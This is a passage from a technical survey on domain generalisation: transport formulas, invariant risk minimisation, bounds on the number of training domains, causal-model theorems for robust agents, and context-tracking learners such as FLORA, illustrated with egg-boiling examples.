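If a learner knows which mechanisms differ between two situations, it is sometimes possible to calculate what will happen in the new one. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, consider a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment on each age group. Doctors in New York, where people are older on average, want to know the effect there without running a second trial. The transport formula is

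P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The expression do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, as in a trial. This differs from observing who takes it, because older people may seek treatment more often. The formula weights the Los Angeles results for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

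Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among the young and by 30 among the old. At a trial site where 80 per cent of people are young, the average gain is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points. At a new site where 30 per cent are young, it is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24 points. A doctor who applied the trial's average to the new site would underestimate the gain by 10 points.

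Now suppose nobody recorded age, but both sites recorded whether people speak the local language fluently. In Pearl and Bareinboim's version of this problem, fluency has no effect on the treatment or the recovery and only goes along with age. Say that at the trial site a quarter of the young and all of the old are fluent, and that 155 of every 200 people at the new site are. There are at least two ways this could have come about:

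| People in every 200 | Trial site | New site, if ages are the same | New site, if people are older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and fluent | 40 | 115 | 15 |
| Young and not fluent | 120 | 45 | 45 |
| Old and fluent | 40 | 40 | 140 |
| Average gain in points | 14 | 14 | 24 |

In the trial, fluent people gain 20 points on average and the others gain 10. Weighting these gains by fluency at the new site gives 17.75, which is wrong whether young people there merely learn the language sooner or the population is older. In the first case, the doctor should use the trial's average unchanged. In the second, the doctor needs the ages. The fluency figures are the same in both cases, so the doctor can't tell from them which one applies. This is a failure of recognisability, because the learner observes a sign of the relevant background but the sign no longer means the same thing.

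The formula also fails if the effect itself varies between sites. Suppose many old people at the new site take another medicine, which cuts their gain from 30 points to 15. The average gain is then 13.5 points, but the formula still gives 24, however accurately the doctor records people's ages.

Pearl and Bareinboim represent such assumptions in selection diagrams, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a marker on every mechanism that may differ between the two populations. Leaving the marker off recovery means assuming that people of the same age respond alike in both places. Algebraic rules then determine whether the trial results, combined with observations of the new population, are enough to calculate the effect there. Pearl and Bareinboim report that this test is complete for average effects, so if the rules yield no formula, none exists without further assumptions. If every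 mechanism has a marker, none of the trial's findings can be transferred to the new population.

The mathematics is sound, but the researcher has to decide where the markers go, and Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram of one population. They also suggest that researchers seldom write such assumptions down because explicit assumptions invite criticism, and instead "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

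### Searching for relations that stay the same

A learner without a causal diagram can look for stable relations directly. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, propose a method for data from several situations:

1. For every possible set of features, test whether a single model that uses only those features fits all the situations, with the same coefficients and the same spread of errors.
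2. Discard the sets that fail, and name as causes the features that appear in every set that passes.
3. For each feature's effect, report a range wide enough to cover the estimates from all the sets that pass.

Suppose that in one kitchen half the eggs boil for ten minutes in the big pot and half for four minutes in the small pot. In another kitchen, 80 per cent of the eggs boil for ten minutes, and someone picks the pots at random.

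| Features in the set | Comparison of the two kitchens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% of all yolks are firm in one, 80% in the other | Fails |
| Pot size | 100% of yolks from the big pot are firm in one, 80% in the other | Fails |
| Boiling time | Each time gives the same result in both | Passes |
| Boiling time and pot size | Each combination found in both gives the same result | Passes |

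Boiling time is the only feature in both sets that pass, so the method returns it as the cause. If only half the eggs in the second kitchen had boiled for ten minutes, 50 per cent of yolks would have been firm in each kitchen and the empty set would have passed too. The empty set contains no features, so the method would have returned no causes.

This caution guarantees that the method names a false cause at most 5 per cent of the time, provided each test wrongly rejects a true model at most 5 per cent of the time. The set of true causes then passes with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and when it does, any feature that appears in every passing set must be a true cause. But the method can miss causes, and data from one situation give no basis for naming any. Its basic form is also slow because it tests every set of features, and thirty features make more than a billion sets.

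The guarantee requires that nothing changes the outcome except through the features on the list. A cook who compares the coast with the village breaks this condition, because air pressure affects the yolk and is not on the list. Even the set containing only boiling time would then fail. The cook could fix this by adding pressure to the list, but would first have to think of it.

Peters and colleagues start from meaningful features, but a photograph consists of pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so it learns to classify by the colour of the ground and mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80 per cent of the cows stand on grass in one and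 90 per cent in the other. The difference suggests that grass is a spurious feature, but researchers usually lose this information by shuffling all their data together.

Arjovsky and colleagues explain their method with a numerical example. A cause X₁ varies at random, the outcome Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is Y plus separate noise. The variances of X₁ and of the noise in Y are both 10 in one training situation and 20 in the other, while the variance of the noise in X₂ is 1 in both. Because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y, the best linear prediction from both features gives it a high weight, 10/11 in one situation and 20/21 in the other. If something outside the system sets X₂ to a million, the prediction will be off by over 900,000. Predicting that Y equals X₁ is less accurate in training, but changes to X₂ don't affect it.

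Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation of the input from which the same final step gives the best predictions in every training situation. This is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation that they call IRMv1:

1. The network predicts the outcomes in each training situation.
2. For each situation, the program calculates how fast the error would change if it multiplied all the predictions by a number slightly different from 1.
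3. The program squares these rates, adds them up, multiplies the total by a constant and adds it to the ordinary prediction error. Training then reduces the sum.

The penalty is zero when no rescaling would improve the predictions in any of the situations. For a prediction of the form aX₁ + bX₂ in the example, this means that

a² + 2ab + 2b² + b²/σ² = a + 2b

where σ² is 10 in one situation and 20 in the other. Only the term b²/σ² differs between them, so the equation can hold in both only if b is zero. That leaves a = 1, which is the causal rule, or a = 0, which always predicts zero and has a large error.

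Two situations are enough here because there is only one spurious feature. Suppose there are two spurious features. In the first kitchen, firm yolks raise the average reading of one by 3 units and of the other by 1. In the second kitchen, they raise them by 1 and 3. Neither feature is stable, but their sum rises by 4 in both kitchens, so it looks like an invariant relation (if the noise is the same and firm yolks are equally common). In a third kitchen, where each reading rises by 1, the sum rises by only 2. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). Unless there are more training situations than spurious features, a rule that relies on spurious features can meet the invariance requirement and make fewer errors in training than the best truly invariant rule. This is a serious problem for photographs, which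 may contain far more spurious features than there are training situations.

Early tests were also discouraging. A common one uses pictures of handwritten digits, coloured so that colour predicts the right answer in training but not in the test. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training on such pictures, while a network given grey versions worked perfectly. Kamath and colleagues, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), found that IRMv1 failed most clearly when colour was the reliable feature and the shape of the digit was not. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, compared a range of methods for generalising to new situations. When all the methods were tuned equally carefully, none clearly beat ordinary training on pooled data.

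Later work has improved the results on coloured pictures. The method in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) comes close to the best achievable accuracy on digits and on pictures of clothing. These tests contain a single spurious feature that the researchers planted, so they are weak evidence of how well the method works on data whose spurious features are unknown. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, add that a learner that achieves stability can lose too much accuracy in doing so. A diagnostic system that is right 60 per cent of the time in every group of patients is stable, but it may be of no practical use. A learner that can recognise its situation can avoid this loss by using an unstable feature wherever that feature works.

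### How many situations a learner must see

Some recent theorems make no causal assumptions and concern only how many situations a learner needs to see. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) suppose that situations are drawn at random from a large family, and that at least one rule in the learner's set works reasonably well in all of them. The learner sees data from n of these situations and must find a rule that works in nearly all the others.

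The answer depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension, which is defined for an acceptable error rate τ, say 30 per cent, and a margin α, say 5 points. A group of situations is "shattered" if, for every way of dividing it into successes and failures, some rule in the set has an error below τ − α in all the successes and above τ in all the failures. A learner who knows that a rule works in some situations in a shattered group cannot infer whether it works in the rest. The dimension d is the size of the largest shattered group.

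Dwork and colleagues prove that the share of new situations in which the learner's rule fails is at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, although for some families this requires adding a few situations and demanding a slightly lower error. If all the situations are similar, d is 1. In general, d is at most of order v log(1/α), where v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the rules. Any set of rules that can be learned from examples in one situation can therefore also be learned across situations.

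The learner has to choose the rule with the lowest error in its worst training situation, because the rule with the lowest average error can do badly in some situations. Suppose one rule has an error of 30 per cent in every situation, while another has no error in half the situations and an error of 50 per cent in the other half. The second rule has the lower average error, 25 per cent, so ordinary training on pooled data selects it.

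Tsibulsky and colleagues study rules that may give several answers at once, such as "soft or medium", and count a rule as successful in a situation if it rarely leaves out the right answer. They prove that with two or more features, linear rules of this kind can shatter any number of situations, so no finite number of training situations guarantees that success in training will carry over. This result is compatible with that of Dwork and colleagues, although the two appear to conflict. Dwork and colleagues leave a margin between success and failure, and their limit on d grows without bound as the margin shrinks, while Tsibulsky and colleagues use a single cut-off with no margin.

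A finite number is enough for Tsibulsky and colleagues if the situations have more in common. They assume that within each class the features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The centre of the distribution may move freely between situations, but its shape may only grow or shrink. The number of situations needed is then of order

k²(m + log(k/δ)) / ε²

where k is the number of possible answers, m the number of features, ε the share of new situations in which the rule may fail, and δ the chance that the guarantee itself fails. Halving ε requires four times as many situations. For a hospital whose "situations" are individual patients with many scans each, this may be realistic. It is much less so when each situation is a whole hospital.

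Both results assume that the new situations come from the same source as the old ones. Twenty coastal kitchens picked at random can support a guarantee about most other coastal kitchens, but not about the village. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*. Their learner sees the correct answers for finitely many inputs from an infinite set and has to work out the rule for the whole set. They prove that if there are more than two candidate rules, then for any number of training inputs, some choice of those inputs makes every learning method fail on at least one of the rules.

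The proof uses three of the rules. With only two possible answers, at least two of the three rules agree on any given input. There are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of rules, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If all the training inputs come from those inputs, the learner cannot tell the two rules apart. For example, a cook may have to choose between "always soft", "firm after eight minutes" and "firm after nine minutes". If every egg the cook has seen boiled for more than nine minutes, the cook cannot tell whether the right number is eight or nine, no matter how many eggs there were.

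Generalisation is easier to guarantee if the order in which inputs arrive is known beforehand. Yang and colleagues cite a result about simple pattern-checking machines with at most q internal states. A learner who has seen the right answers for all strings of up to 2q − 2 symbols can identify the machine, and so predict its answers for strings of any length. But this guarantee holds only for moving from short strings to long ones. For an infinite set of rules sorted by complexity, Yang and colleagues show that a different order of inputs can make the amount of training needed grow faster than any limit chosen in advance. A guarantee therefore depends on both the rules and the order. This is the no-free-lunch problem applied to situations, since the learner needs some regularity in how new situations relate to old ones.

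### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that copes with a large enough range of changes has learned an approximate causal model of its environment, however it was trained. The earlier results instead start from assumptions about the world and derive what a learner can do.

In their set-up, the agent sees some of the variables in its environment and makes one decision. An outsider may set any variable to some value, change it by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, or choose at random between several such changes. The agent knows which change the outsider made but gets no chance to practise under it. Its regret is how far its expected reward falls below what the best possible decision would bring.

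A guessing game shows how decisions can reveal a model. A guesser earns one coin for saying correctly whether a seven-minute egg is firm. Before each guess, an experimenter replaces the egg with a firm one with probability q, and tells the guesser what q is. If a proportion p of ordinary seven-minute eggs are firm, the chance that this one is firm is q + (1 − q)p, so as q rises, a perfect guesser switches from "soft" to "firm" when that chance passes one half. An observer who sees the switch at q = 1/6 can calculate from the guesses alone that p is 0.4. If the guesser's regret can be as high as 0.02 coins, the switch may come slightly early or late, and the estimate of p could be wrong by about 0.012.

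Richens and Everitt extend this to every variable that affects the reward, including ones the agent never sees. An observer can recover both the causal diagram and its probabilities by finding the mixtures of changes at which the agent's decision switches. The recovery is exact if the agent is perfect; otherwise, the errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret as long as the regret is small, and weak causal links may be missed. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions under all these changes.

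The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent has low regret under all mixtures of such changes to all the variables in the environment.
- Its decision does not affect the variables that determine its reward. This covers a guest who guesses how an egg will turn out, but not a cook who chooses the boiling time. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to such cases.
- Some change in the environment would alter the best decision.
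- The environment is not one of a set of finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable affects only the spread of the rewards and never their average.

Telling the agent what has changed does not weaken the result. An agent that copes without being told could also cope if it were told, so it must have learned at least as much.

Richens and Everitt show that the agent's decisions, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model. They don't show that the agent stores this information as a diagram, or that it can use it for anything other than making those decisions. Nor do they show that training will produce such an agent. If the training data record only how often two variables occur together, the agent generally cannot learn from them which one causes the other, and so cannot become robust to changes in both.

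The theorem reaches a strong conclusion because it assumes an agent that is robust to every change, and few real agents come close to that. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to have learned only part of the causal model, and a simple model is such a part. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that has learned nothing about one of the causes of its reward must do badly after some change that involves that cause.

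## Algorithms that learn when a model applies

A cook who keeps one egg-boiling time for the coast and another for the village has to know which to use. This requires features that identify the context, even if those features alone are of little use for predicting how an egg will cook.

### Features that matter only in combination

Turney, in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, divides the features a learner might use into three types:

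- A primary feature gives some information about the outcome by itself.
- A contextual feature gives none by itself, but does so in combination with other features.
- An irrelevant feature gives none, either alone or in combination.

A feature X is primary if P(outcome | X) differs from P(outcome) for some value of X. It is contextual if the two never differ, but there is a set S of other features for which P(outcome | X, S) differs from P(outcome | S). If no such set exists, X is irrelevant. When a program recognises spoken vowels, for example, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual and their hair colour is irrelevant.

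Altitude can be a contextual feature for eggs. Suppose a cook boils equal numbers of eggs in four ways:

| Place | Boiling time | Firm yolks |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | 4 minutes | 0% |
| Coast | 10 minutes | 100% |
| Village | 10 minutes | 40% |
| Village | 12 minutes | 60% |

Half the yolks are firm in each place, so altitude alone doesn't help predict which ones. A ten-minute egg is firm 70 per cent of the time, so the best guess is "firm". But a ten-minute egg from the village is firm only 40 per cent of the time, so the best guess is "soft". Turney's example works the same way. The probability of an outcome is 44 per cent given one feature, and it rises to 53 per cent when a second feature, useless by itself, is added.

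Altitude is contextual here only because the cook boils eggs for longer in the village. If the cook used the same times in both places, fewer village eggs would be firm and altitude would become a primary feature. A feature's type therefore depends on the data as well as on the feature itself, and can change when people change their habits.

Turney corrected a flaw in an earlier version of the definitions. If the cook records altitude in both metres and feet, neither record adds information to the other, so the earlier version would have classed both as irrelevant. The new version requires only that altitude be informative when combined with some set of features, and boiling time alone is enough.

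Applying the definitions to real data is harder. Chance variation makes nearly every feature look slightly informative, so a program has to ignore small differences. It also can't check every combination of features in a reasonable time. Turney offered no theorems or experiments showing how well a program could apply the definitions.

### Five ways to use a contextual feature

Turney, in *The Management of Context-Sensitive Features*, reviews five strategies and illustrates the problem with body temperature, which both illness and exercise raise. Suppose healthy people average 36.5°C after a night's sleep and 37.5°C after exercise, and illness adds one degree in either case. A thermometer reading of 37.5°C then suggests illness in someone who has just woken up but good health in someone who has just exercised.

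| Strategy | How a program could apply it to the thermometer |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Subtract the average reading for people in the same context before classifying |
| Expansion | Treat recent exercise as one more input |
| Classifier selection | Use a cut-off of 37°C after sleep and 38°C after exercise |
| Classification adjustment | Classify everyone by the same cut-off, then correct the result for those who have exercised |
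| Weighting | Rely less on temperature after exercise and more on other symptoms |

Each strategy has a weakness. Normalisation, for example, needs a similar share of ill people in each context. If nearly everyone who comes to a clinic after exercise is ill, their average reading will be high, and subtracting it will make them look healthy. Classifier selection avoids this problem, but each classifier has less data to learn from.

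Turney tested normalisation, expansion and weighting on two tasks, using a program that gives each case the class of the most similar case in memory. Using all three raised accuracy in recognising spoken vowels from 56 to 66 per cent. The gains from using each one alone added up to only 3 points, so most of the improvement came from combining them. In predicting hepatitis outcomes, using all three raised accuracy by 13 points, from 71 to 84 per cent, but the separate gains added up to 12 points. Turney had no explanation for the difference.

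All five strategies need a record of the context, but people often take the context for granted and forget to record it. Turney suggests two ways to recover the context. A program can group similar cases and treat each group as a context, or it can use the order of the records, since events close together in time tend to share a context. A cook who forgot to note the kitchen could sort the notebook by date and look for the day when eggs boiled for ten minutes stopped coming out firm.

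### When a cue stops working

Cues rarely identify a context with certainty. For example, an inn might buy equal numbers of trays of boiled eggs from two kitchens. The first kitchen pencils a cross on its firm eggs and the second on its soft ones, so a waiter has to know which kitchen a tray came from to know what a cross means. The trays have no labels, but 90 per cent of the first kitchen's trays are blue, compared with 20 per cent of the second's.

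| Trays in every 200 | First kitchen | Second kitchen | Chance that it is from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Other colours | 10 | 80 | 11% |

Bayes' rule gives the figure for blue trays:

P(first | blue) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

A waiter who uses tray colour as a guide will read the crosses correctly on 170 of every 200 trays. The calculation also depends on how common each context is. If only one tray in ten came from the first kitchen, a blue tray would have a 33 per cent chance of being from there.

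Suppose the kitchens start sharing their trays, so that 55 per cent of the trays from each are blue. The right figure for a blue tray is then 50 per cent, but the waiter still believes it is 82 per cent and misreads half the trays. Counting blue trays won't reveal the problem, because there are still 110 in every 200, but cutting open an egg will. Each kitchen marks its eggs consistently, so one egg shows how to read the whole tray.

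Seeing more trays can even make the waiter's judgement worse. If each morning's delivery comes from a single kitchen, every blue tray multiplies the odds in favour of the first kitchen by 4.5, so three in a row make the waiter 99 per cent sure that the delivery came from there. Once the kitchens share their trays, blue trays are no longer evidence for either kitchen, but three in a row still make the waiter 99 per cent sure.

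### Tracking a context that nobody can see

A program can also look for changes of context in its own errors. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, describe a family of such programs, called FLORA. The program receives examples one at a time, predicts each outcome and then finds out whether it was right. It works roughly as follows:

1. It keeps a window of recent examples and a rule that fits them.
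2. If accuracy is below 70 per cent and falling, or if only a complicated rule fits the window, it suspects a change of context and shortens the window by 20 per cent, dropping the oldest examples.
3. If the rule is simple and accurate, it keeps the window at about the same length. Otherwise it lets the window grow.
4. A version called FLORA3 also stores rules that have proved stable. When it suspects a change, it takes the stored rule that best matches the window, adapts it to the examples there and adopts the result if it is simpler than the current rule.

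Widmer and Kubat tested the programs on blocks of different sizes, colours and shapes. The target was first "small and red", then "green or circular", then "medium or large". It changed every 40 examples, and the cycle ran three times. Once old targets began to return, FLORA3 usually recovered faster than FLORA2, which stores no old rules. Before that, FLORA3 sometimes did worse, because it brought back an old rule when it needed a new one. It usually kept between four and seven stored rules and never settled on exactly three, one for each target.

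Stored rules can do lasting harm if they are wrong. Widmer and Kubat report in *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* that FLORA3 stored rules that were too general in two of ten runs, and then did much worse than FLORA2 on the third target.

Wrong labels also cause trouble, because they produce prediction errors just as a change of context does. FLORA3 drops part of a rule as soon as one example contradicts it. A later version, FLORA4, keeps that part as long as its record is reliably better than guessing from how common each outcome is. FLORA4 reacted more slowly to real changes at first but then regained high accuracy sooner, and its advantage was larger when 20 per cent of the labels were random.

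No program can track every kind of change. If the right answer switches at random between "always yes" and "always no" after each example, past examples are useless. Widmer and Kubat cite a more precise limit, from Helmbold and Long, for two simple classes of rules. With n features, a learner can keep its error rate below ε only if the rule changes on at most a fraction of order ε²/n of cases from one example to the next. FLORA instead relies on changes being rare, though they may be large.

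The evidence for FLORA comes mostly from invented problems. Widmer and Kubat tried FLORA3 on medical records that a colleague thought might contain changes of context. They could find none, and FLORA3 did worse than an ordinary learning program. In *Tracking Context Changes Through Meta-Learning*, Widmer later added a second level of learning that searches for features that signal the current context. This improved accuracy substantially in some tests, including several on real problems. It also makes the program depend on cues again, so the program must detect when a cue stops working.

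### Models that compete for regions

FLORA uses one rule at a time. The algorithm that Edmonds published in 2001 instead lets many models spread over a problem, each in the part that suits it. It is a form of genetic programming, in which a program breeds formulas by copying and recombining the more successful ones. Normally every formula has to compete over the whole problem, so one that works very well in a small part of it dies out. Edmonds gives each formula a position and tests it only nearby:

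1. Scatter random formulas across the problem.
2. Pick a point at random, then pick several formulas, favouring those close to the point.
3. Measure how well each of them fits the data in a neighbourhood of the point.
4. Usually, copy the best one into the next generation. Occasionally, combine the best two instead.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the new generation is full, then start on the next.

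Edmonds tried this on historical sunspot counts, with 723 formulas and 50 generations. The formulas predicted each count from the date and from the counts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 periods earlier. Four separate runs used neighbourhoods of 1, 3, 5 and 7 points. Smaller neighbourhoods gave a better average fit, but a formula that has to match only one number can do so without capturing any pattern.

In the run with neighbourhoods of 7, two families of formulas came to cover much of the record. Edmonds put formulas in the same family if their first 25 characters matched. The largest family held 260 positions, the second 187 and the third only 31. Some families seemed to occupy recognisable stretches of the record.

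This is weak evidence that the algorithm found real contexts. Edmonds judged the stretches by eye and did not report how well the formulas predicted later sunspots or whether they beat a single formula for the whole record. The stretches also lie in the past, so to reuse a formula, a learner would have to work out what that formula's stretches have in common, such as a rising number of sunspots, and look for that in new data.

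Edmonds acknowledges that the algorithm does not take this step and proposes some principles for a program that would. If several models work in similar regions, the program should treat those regions as one context. If most of the models in a context also work under some new condition, the program should extend the context to include that condition. It should drop a context that has few models left.

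### When several models fail together

Two more of the principles generalise how the cook checked the potatoes and rice after finding a runny yolk. The program should correct or remove a model that fails alone, but if most of a context's models fail at once, it should restrict the context.

The argument works well if the models fail independently. Suppose the cook misjudges the context on 10 per cent of days, and each of the three rules fails 90 per cent of the time in the wrong context and 10 per cent in the right one. The chance that the context is wrong is then about 1 per cent if only the egg rule fails and about 99 per cent if all three fail.

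But the models may share a source of error. Suppose the cook times everything with the same kitchen timer, which runs fast on another 10 per cent of days, and that this also makes each rule fail 90 per cent of the time. When all three rules fail, the wrong context and the faulty timer are equally likely, at about 50 per cent each. A cook who follows the principle will decide that the rules don't apply in this kitchen, and will keep using the same timer in the next one. A check that doesn't involve the timer, such as putting a thermometer in the boiling water, would be better.

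Learned models often share errors because they often learn from the same data. The formulas in Edmonds's algorithm also descend from one another, so a mistake in an ancestor can affect a whole family. Several failures in one family may therefore provide little more information than a single failure.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a new context may break only one model. Schölkopf and colleagues expect most changes to affect only a few mechanisms. If the cook's supplier switches to goose eggs, the egg rule fails, but the potatoes and rice cook as usual. A cook following the principle would rewrite the egg rule, even though it will be right again when the hens' eggs return. The cook should instead keep the old rule, add one for goose eggs, and learn to recognise a goose egg.

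### Learning to use other inputs as context

Large language models can pick up a task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers call this in-context learning. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, use the same idea to help a network adapt to new situations. If a handwritten character is hard to read, for instance, it helps to see how the same person writes other characters, even if nobody says what those are. Their method, in-context risk minimisation, trains a network to use such clues:

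1. Pick a training situation at random, such as one person's handwriting, and draw a sequence of inputs from it.
2. Have the network predict the outcome for each input, using that input and the earlier ones in the sequence but not the earlier outcomes.
3. Adjust the network to reduce its errors, then repeat with another situation.
4. In a new situation, let the network use the inputs that have arrived so far in the same way.

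Invariant risk minimisation discards features whose relation to the outcome changes. Gupta and colleagues instead add information about the situation, which can make the relation stable again, as when the cook includes air pressure in the egg rule.

With no earlier inputs, an ideally trained network provably predicts as well as the best model for the pooled training data. As it sees more inputs from a training situation, its performance approaches that of the best model for that situation, provided that the inputs reveal what matters about the situation.

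For new situations, the proof assumes that the features in each of two classes follow a bell-shaped distribution. It also assumes that the new situation resembles some training situation more closely than it resembles any training situation with the two classes swapped. The second assumption is necessary because inputs without outcomes can show that there are two groups but not which group belongs to which class. For example, a waiter can see that half the eggs on a tray have crosses without knowing whether those are the firm ones.

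Gupta and colleagues tested the method on four sets of images. The table gives average percentage accuracy in situations not used in training. For the last column, they trained the network on sequences that mixed images from all the situations.

| Task | What varies | Ordinary training | In-context, no earlier images | In-context, 100 earlier images | Mixed sequences, 100 earlier images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
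| Handwritten characters | Writer | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 80.9 |
| Rotated digits | Angle | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 92.7 |
| Tumour detection | Hospital | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Distorted photographs | Type of distortion | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.3 |

The handwriting results give the clearest support. The network does better than one trained in the ordinary way only after it has been given other characters by the same writer, and most of the gain disappears if its training sequences mix writers. Accuracy for the hardest writer also rises from 59.0 to 70.6 per cent.

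The largest gain, on tumours, has a different cause. The network reaches 92.0 per cent before it receives any other image from the new hospital, and mixing hospitals in training makes almost no difference, so its success cannot come from recognising the hospital. The type of network isn't responsible either, because the same type scored only 50.1 per cent when Gupta and colleagues trained it without sequences. They suggest that training on sequences taught the network to pick out better features, which isn't evidence that it learned when to apply which rule.

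### When context can help

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, prove that a set of other inputs from the same situation can improve a prediction only if two conditions hold:

- The set reveals something about the situation that the input itself does not.
- Knowing the situation would improve the prediction from that input.

Once the learner has the input, the other inputs can help predict the outcome only through what they reveal about the situation. They therefore help only if they add information about the situation and if knowing the situation would improve the prediction. Meeting both conditions doesn't quite guarantee a benefit, but if the set of inputs identifies the situation exactly, the second condition is enough.

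Both moves from the earlier egg examples fail this test. The move between the family and the café fails the second condition, because a seven-minute egg has the same 40 per cent chance of being firm in both. Context does not help there or in any other covariate shift. The move between the coast and the village fails the first condition. Knowing the place would help a great deal, but the cook used the same boiling times in both, so a list of them does not reveal the altitude.

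Müller and colleagues check the conditions on real data by training models with and without each piece of information. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a single picture is nearly always enough to identify its style, so other pictures add nothing. In OfficeHome, other pictures help to identify the source, but knowing the source does not help to name the object. As the conditions predict, context did not help on either collection.

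A learner can also use a set of inputs to detect that a situation is new. Müller and colleagues used coloured digits for which colour is a good guide to the answer in training but a misleading one in the new situation. Their program compares a summary of several images with summaries from training. If the new summary is similar to those from training, the program uses a model that relies on colour. Otherwise, it uses one that relies on shape.

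| Model | Accuracy in familiar situations | Accuracy in the new situation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, relies on colour | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Relies on shape | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Chooses after seeing a set of images | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Chooses after seeing one image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

One image is not enough to identify the kind of situation, because every combination of colour and digit occurs in both. A set of images can show that a common combination has become rare. However, the researchers assumed that a model based on shape was already available, and finding one is the hard part of learning invariant relations. The method would also miss the change at the inn, where the trays and crosses look the same as before.

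A program that always detects a new situation may still predict poorly in it. In another test, a program learned to predict bicycle rentals from the weather, using data from spring, summer and autumn. Given a set of winter inputs, it always detected that the season was new. But because it had no winter model to switch to, its mean squared error still rose from 2.09 to 5.7, only slightly better than the 6.08 of a model without context.

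### Recent methods

Yan and Guo (2025), in *Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, adapt a trained network using a simple summary of the situation, such as the average features of a small batch of inputs. They report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. The summary contains no outcomes, so the two conditions of Müller and colleagues limit what it can add.

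A model can learn more from examples that include outcomes. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests a network that predicts how a simple visual world will change after an action. Each training world followed a single mechanism, while each test world combined two. The network predicted 31.6 per cent of results correctly with no examples from the new world, and 69.3 per cent with 256 examples. A separate test paired the actions in the examples with the wrong results. Accuracy fell from 69.1 to 29.2 per cent, slightly below the 31.8 per cent reached with no examples, so the network was using the relation between actions and results, not just the look of the new world.

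The examples also have to come from a situation where the same relation holds. Many systems search a database for past cases that resemble the current one. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that if the relation between input and outcome is different in the database, no method that uses only the database can always avoid some remaining error. The cook in the village has this problem with the notes from the coast, where the cases most similar to a ten-minute egg are other ten-minute eggs, all of them firm.

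An algorithm that is given information about how situations differ can sometimes work out what to do in a new one. The method in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) estimates how a small change in a known property of the situation would alter the results of each action. It assumes that the effect is proportional to the change, and uses this to generate training data for nearby situations. Similarly, a cook who measured how the time needed to boil an egg varies over the first few hundred metres of altitude could estimate the time for a village slightly higher up. Much further up, the estimate would be too short, because the time needed rises faster and faster as the boiling point of water falls towards the temperature at which a yolk becomes firm.

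## Experiments with networks trained on controlled tasks

Suppose a cook finds that a small egg takes 8 minutes to become firm at the coast and 12 minutes in a mountain village, and that a large egg takes 10 minutes at the coast. Egg size and altitude each multiply the boiling time by a separate factor, at least roughly, so the cook can work out without boiling one that a large egg in the village should take 12 × 10/8 = 15 minutes. Someone who had only memorised the three times could not predict the fourth.

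To find out whether a neural network has separated the factors or memorised the cases, researchers can build an artificial world in which they know every factor, leave some cases out of the training data, and test the network on those. Its accuracy on familiar cases does not show which it has done.

### New combinations of familiar properties

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to name two properties of a picture, such as the colour and shape of an object. Each property has n possible values, so the combinations form a grid with n rows and n columns. During training, the network sees only k combinations for each value. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, for example, the training pictures cover 8 of the 16 combinations:

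| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | training | training | test | test |
| Green | test | training | training | test |
| Blue | test | test | training | training |
| Yellow | training | test | test | training |

With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones. On coloured pictures of handwritten digits, for instance, accuracy in recognising the digit fell by about 78 per cent. In every collection of pictures, however, accuracy on at least one property fell by only 3 to 17 per cent. One would expect this if the network learned the easier property and then relied on it to predict the other.

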